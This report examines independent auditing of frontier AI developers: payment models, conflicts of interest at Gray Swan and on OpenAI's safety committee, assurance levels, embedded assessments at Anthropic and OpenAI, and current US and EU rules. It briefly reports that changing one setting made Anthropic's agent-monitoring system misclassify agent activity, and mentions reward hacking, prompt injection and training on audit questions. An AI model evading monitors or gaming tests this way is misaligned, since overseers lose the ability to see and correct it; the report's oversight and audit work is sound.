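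Brundage and his co-authors accept that fixed fees don't solve this, and list other ways to pay. Insurers could hire the auditors, since an insurer that has to pay for harm wants an accurate estimate of it. A regulator could pay from a central fund, or the whole industry could pay a levy. Large customers in fields such as medicine might also pay. There is little evidence about how well any of these would work, so they call for urgent research without recommending one. Several of the co-authors work for organisations that would probably carry out the audits, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in more audits taking place, although the rules on conflicts of interest would restrict those organisations' business.

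### A worked example: Gray Swan

The security company Gray Swan has several of the ties these rules are meant to control. Forbes reports that AI developers provide most of its revenue, and lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and ByteDance as users of its services. The company also ranks many of the same developers' models in its public Frontier Hazard Tracker.

Gray Swan sells protection as well as tests. Its *Find AI Failures Before They Find You* advertises a filter, Cygnal, to block attacks on the weaknesses that its automated attacker, Shade, has found. Selling both is useful to customers, but it means the company earns more when its tests worry people.

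Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter also helps to oversee OpenAI, its first customer. On his website, Kolter describes himself as Gray Swan's chief technical adviser and a member of OpenAI's board, where he chairs the safety and security committee. The committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Fortune (2025) reports that the committee can halt the release of a model it finds unsafe. Kolter is not on the board of OpenAI's for-profit company, but Fortune reports that he can attend all its meetings and see the information it receives about safety decisions.

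A testing firm that wants to keep its clients has a reason to report mild results, while one that sells filters has a reason to report alarming ones. Kolter's committee may have to judge a model that his company, Gray Swan, was paid to test, and halting the release would upset a Gray Swan customer. Nobody has shown that these interests changed a result or a decision, and Kolter's knowledge of attacks is a good reason to want him on the committee.

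Gray Swan (2026) addresses the problem by separating its public tests from the private ones it runs for developers. It pays for the public tests itself, keeps full editorial control and has published a policy on conflicts of interest. Anyone may examine and cite the results, which is probably the most valuable safeguard because outsiders can check published data without trusting the company.

The tracker's results don't appear to favour customers or partners. Gray Swan built 12 of its 17 benchmarks with Nvidia, yet an Nvidia model did worst on prompt injection. Models from Google and xAI did badly on reward hacking. However, a comparison among clients can't show whether the firm is too gentle with all of them. No client pays for the public tests directly, but the company that does pay for them earns most of its income from the firms it ranks.

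Gray Swan would struggle to meet a strict version of the auditing rules. The company has not published the share of its revenue that comes from the six developers, but if it were, say, 60%, split equally, each would account for 10%, and any uneven split would push at least one of them over the lower limit. Selling Cygnal might count as a service that an auditor can't provide to a company it audits. Kolter could hardly lead an audit of OpenAI while sitting on its board.

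Paul Christiano's appointment to the same board shows one way to handle such a tie. Christiano advises CAISI, the US government centre that tests AI models. When he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety committee, the Foundation announced that he would step aside at CAISI from everything to do with OpenAI and from all model evaluations. Outsiders can understand this rule, but it means the government loses one of its most experienced evaluators. A comparable statement about Kolter would list the committee decisions he leaves to others. If he already steps aside from some, a public register would show it.

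Gray Swan's business model is common. Aaron Holmes reports in *Why It Pays to Hack OpenAI and Anthropic Models* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all hired Irregular too. FAR.AI explains in *We are committed to transparency* that its contracts often prevent it from discussing its tests of unreleased models, but it promises never to sign a contract that would stop it from commenting freely on models the public can use. That promise protects work like its leaderboard, which embarrassed two large developers. The public still learns least about FAR.AI's tests of unreleased models, for which it has the most access.

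### How much an auditor sees

Most evaluators can only send prompts to a model and read the answers, much like ordinary users, so even an honest audit can miss a great deal. Brundage and his co-authors propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much an audit's conclusions rest on trust.

At AAL-1, which matches the best current practice, the auditor sees some confidential material but relies heavily on what the company provides. One of the first examples was METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. At AAL-2, the auditor relies less on the company's statements and examines the whole organisation. The two highest levels are not yet feasible. An AAL-4 audit would be thorough enough to rule out serious deception by the company. The group recommends AAL-1 for frontier developers generally and says the most advanced should reach AAL-2 soon.

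If a company withheld something without a good reason, the auditor would be allowed to draw an unfavourable conclusion, as accountants may. The company would also promise not to keep the auditor's questions or train on them, since a model trained on the questions would pass the test too easily. Each certificate would name the model version and safeguards it covered, and would lapse or drop to a lower level after an important change. This would suit a product that changes every few weeks much better than a single report before release.

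### Working inside the company

In an *embedded assessment*, outside evaluators work inside the developer, usually in its offices, with access similar to that of the company's own risk assessors. Nuclear power stations and banks already accept on-site inspectors. Charnock and colleagues argue that AI developers need them too, because many risks depend on how a company uses and monitors its models internally, which testers can't see if they only have access to the finished model.

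The evaluators and the company would first agree on terms, including what the evaluators may see, how they handle secrets and what legal protection they have. The evaluators would then inspect and attack the company's systems, question its staff and read documents such as incident reports. They would publish detailed findings at least every three months. The company could remove sensitive details before publication, but could not remove a finding because it was embarrassing, and the evaluators would tell readers if a cut affected the conclusions. The company would then publish a plan for dealing with the evaluators' recommendations. Serious problems it left unsolved would go to its board, and eventually to the government.

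METR carried out the first assessment of this kind in March 2026. One staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic, attacking part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. METR found that changing a single setting made the system misclassify an agent's activity, so the monitoring would probably miss that activity. The evaluators called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure. This is the best evidence for embedded work. It also weakens the case for leaving tests to developers because, although knowledge of a system matters, an outsider learned enough in three weeks to find a flaw that insiders had missed.

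The second assessment was less satisfactory. Staff from METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face breach. Being there let them ask how OpenAI had put together its data and request fuller records, but they couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the data from OpenAI's infrastructure. There was so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

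Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since committed his company to an ongoing arrangement, and OpenAI's Sam Altman has promised evaluators access like an employee's. Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella have expressed general support. Charnock and colleagues want the assessments to run continuously because a company's systems change constantly. Until that is possible, they would accept regular visits, with extra ones after a serious incident.

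Companies reasonably object that an evaluator who works in their building will overhear things that have nothing to do with the assessment. Company-owned devices, escorts and a ban on joining a competitor soon afterwards reduce this risk. Charnock and colleagues suggest that an evaluator under such a ban could in some respects be a smaller risk than an employee, who may be free to move straight to a rival. They give the example of senior American bank examiners, who are barred for a year from taking paid work from a bank they supervised.

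Inviting evaluators in also carries a legal risk, because a court could demand their reports. After a data breach at the bank Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a security consultant's report on the breach. As long as assessments are voluntary, a developer that allows them takes a risk that a competitor can avoid by refusing. This seems a better argument for making assessments compulsory than for avoiding them.

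Charnock and colleagues mention exit clauses, which could let a developer withdraw before the findings appear. These might persuade a hesitant company to take part. They would also let the company publish only the flattering reports, which would undo much of the benefit unless the public learned that an assessment had begun and then stopped.

Evaluators who stay for months may also come to see the staff as colleagues. Cooling-off periods and disclosure help with this, and rotating the evaluators probably would too, although each new person would need weeks to learn the systems. Some tests should be run entirely from outside the company. Brundage and his co-authors point out, for example, that a test of a company's account monitoring requires an ordinary account, because special treatment would spoil the result.

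### What the rules now require

Few rules oblige a developer to admit outside testers, and those that do leave it a lot of room.

| Measure | What it provides | Force |
|---|---|---|
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Independent outside evaluators test signatories' models, if qualified ones are available | Voluntary to sign, but signatories that comply are presumed to meet the EU's AI Act |
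| Illinois law SB 315 | Large frontier developers hire an independent auditor every year | Binding under state law |
| US executive order of June 2, 2026 | Developers may give the government up to 30 days' early access to certain models | Voluntary |
| White House accord of September 29, 2026 | Six companies hire outside auditors by December 31 | No apparent legal force |

Under the EU code, evaluators are supposed to keep testing a model once it is on the market. According to Brundage's group, most leading developers had signed the code by January 2026, but Meta and the Chinese companies had not. The exception for a shortage of assessors could matter a great deal, because the same group reported that only a few hundred people worked full-time on independent evaluation of frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, Apollo Research had between 15 and 20, and Britain's AISI had more than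 100 technical staff.

The Illinois audit checks whether a developer has complied with the law, which requires it to publish its plan for managing catastrophic risks. An auditor could presumably pass a company that followed an undemanding plan. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports that California signed laws in October 2026 that set up a process for validating AI auditors. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes independent evaluation.

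The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the government only limited access to models. The director of the National Security Agency uses secret benchmarks to decide which models are "covered frontier models". The benchmarks measure hacking ability, so a model that was dangerous only in biology would fall outside the order. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they share the model with other trusted partners, so a company that offered three days would still be within the order. An earlier draft proposed 90 days, and PPC Land reports that Trump put off signing it after the industry objected.

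The order also states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence for new models. The government could still act against a model while testing was voluntary: ten days after Trump signed the order, it used export controls to force Fable 5 offline. Officials finished the detailed framework by August 1, according to Semafor, but would not say whether they would publish it. If they do not, companies they have not briefed might have to decide whether to join without reading the terms. CAISI has separate voluntary agreements to test models before release, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says these cover biological and chemical risks as well as hacking.

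In the one-page September accord, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX agreed to four layers of checks: internal controls, a team that makes sure the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives reports from the team and the auditor. The companies met officials on December 3 and agreed on dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company will have an internal team and an outside auditor in place by December 31, and minimum standards for its internal controls by January 31, 2027. The board committees will "aim" to meet by the January date.

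The companies are due to hire auditors a month before they have to settle the standards those auditors will check. Each company also chooses its own auditor, an arrangement that Brundage's group wanted the field to move away from by the end of 2026. The published accounts of the accord don't cover how deep the auditors' access must be, or whether anyone outside the company will read their reports. It seems a company could comply either by appointing an embedded team on the terms that Charnock and colleagues recommend or by paying a consultant to review its paperwork.

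Some members of Congress doubt that this is enough. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that Representative Lori Trahan criticised Trump's task force for lacking a lasting strategy backed by Congress, and that Representative Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce real protections or only publicity. The task force has 120 days to report. Its charter reportedly asks it to consider whether AI companies should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get round their safeguards. Such a duty would give officials information that developers can now withhold, but it would not by itself give outside testers access.
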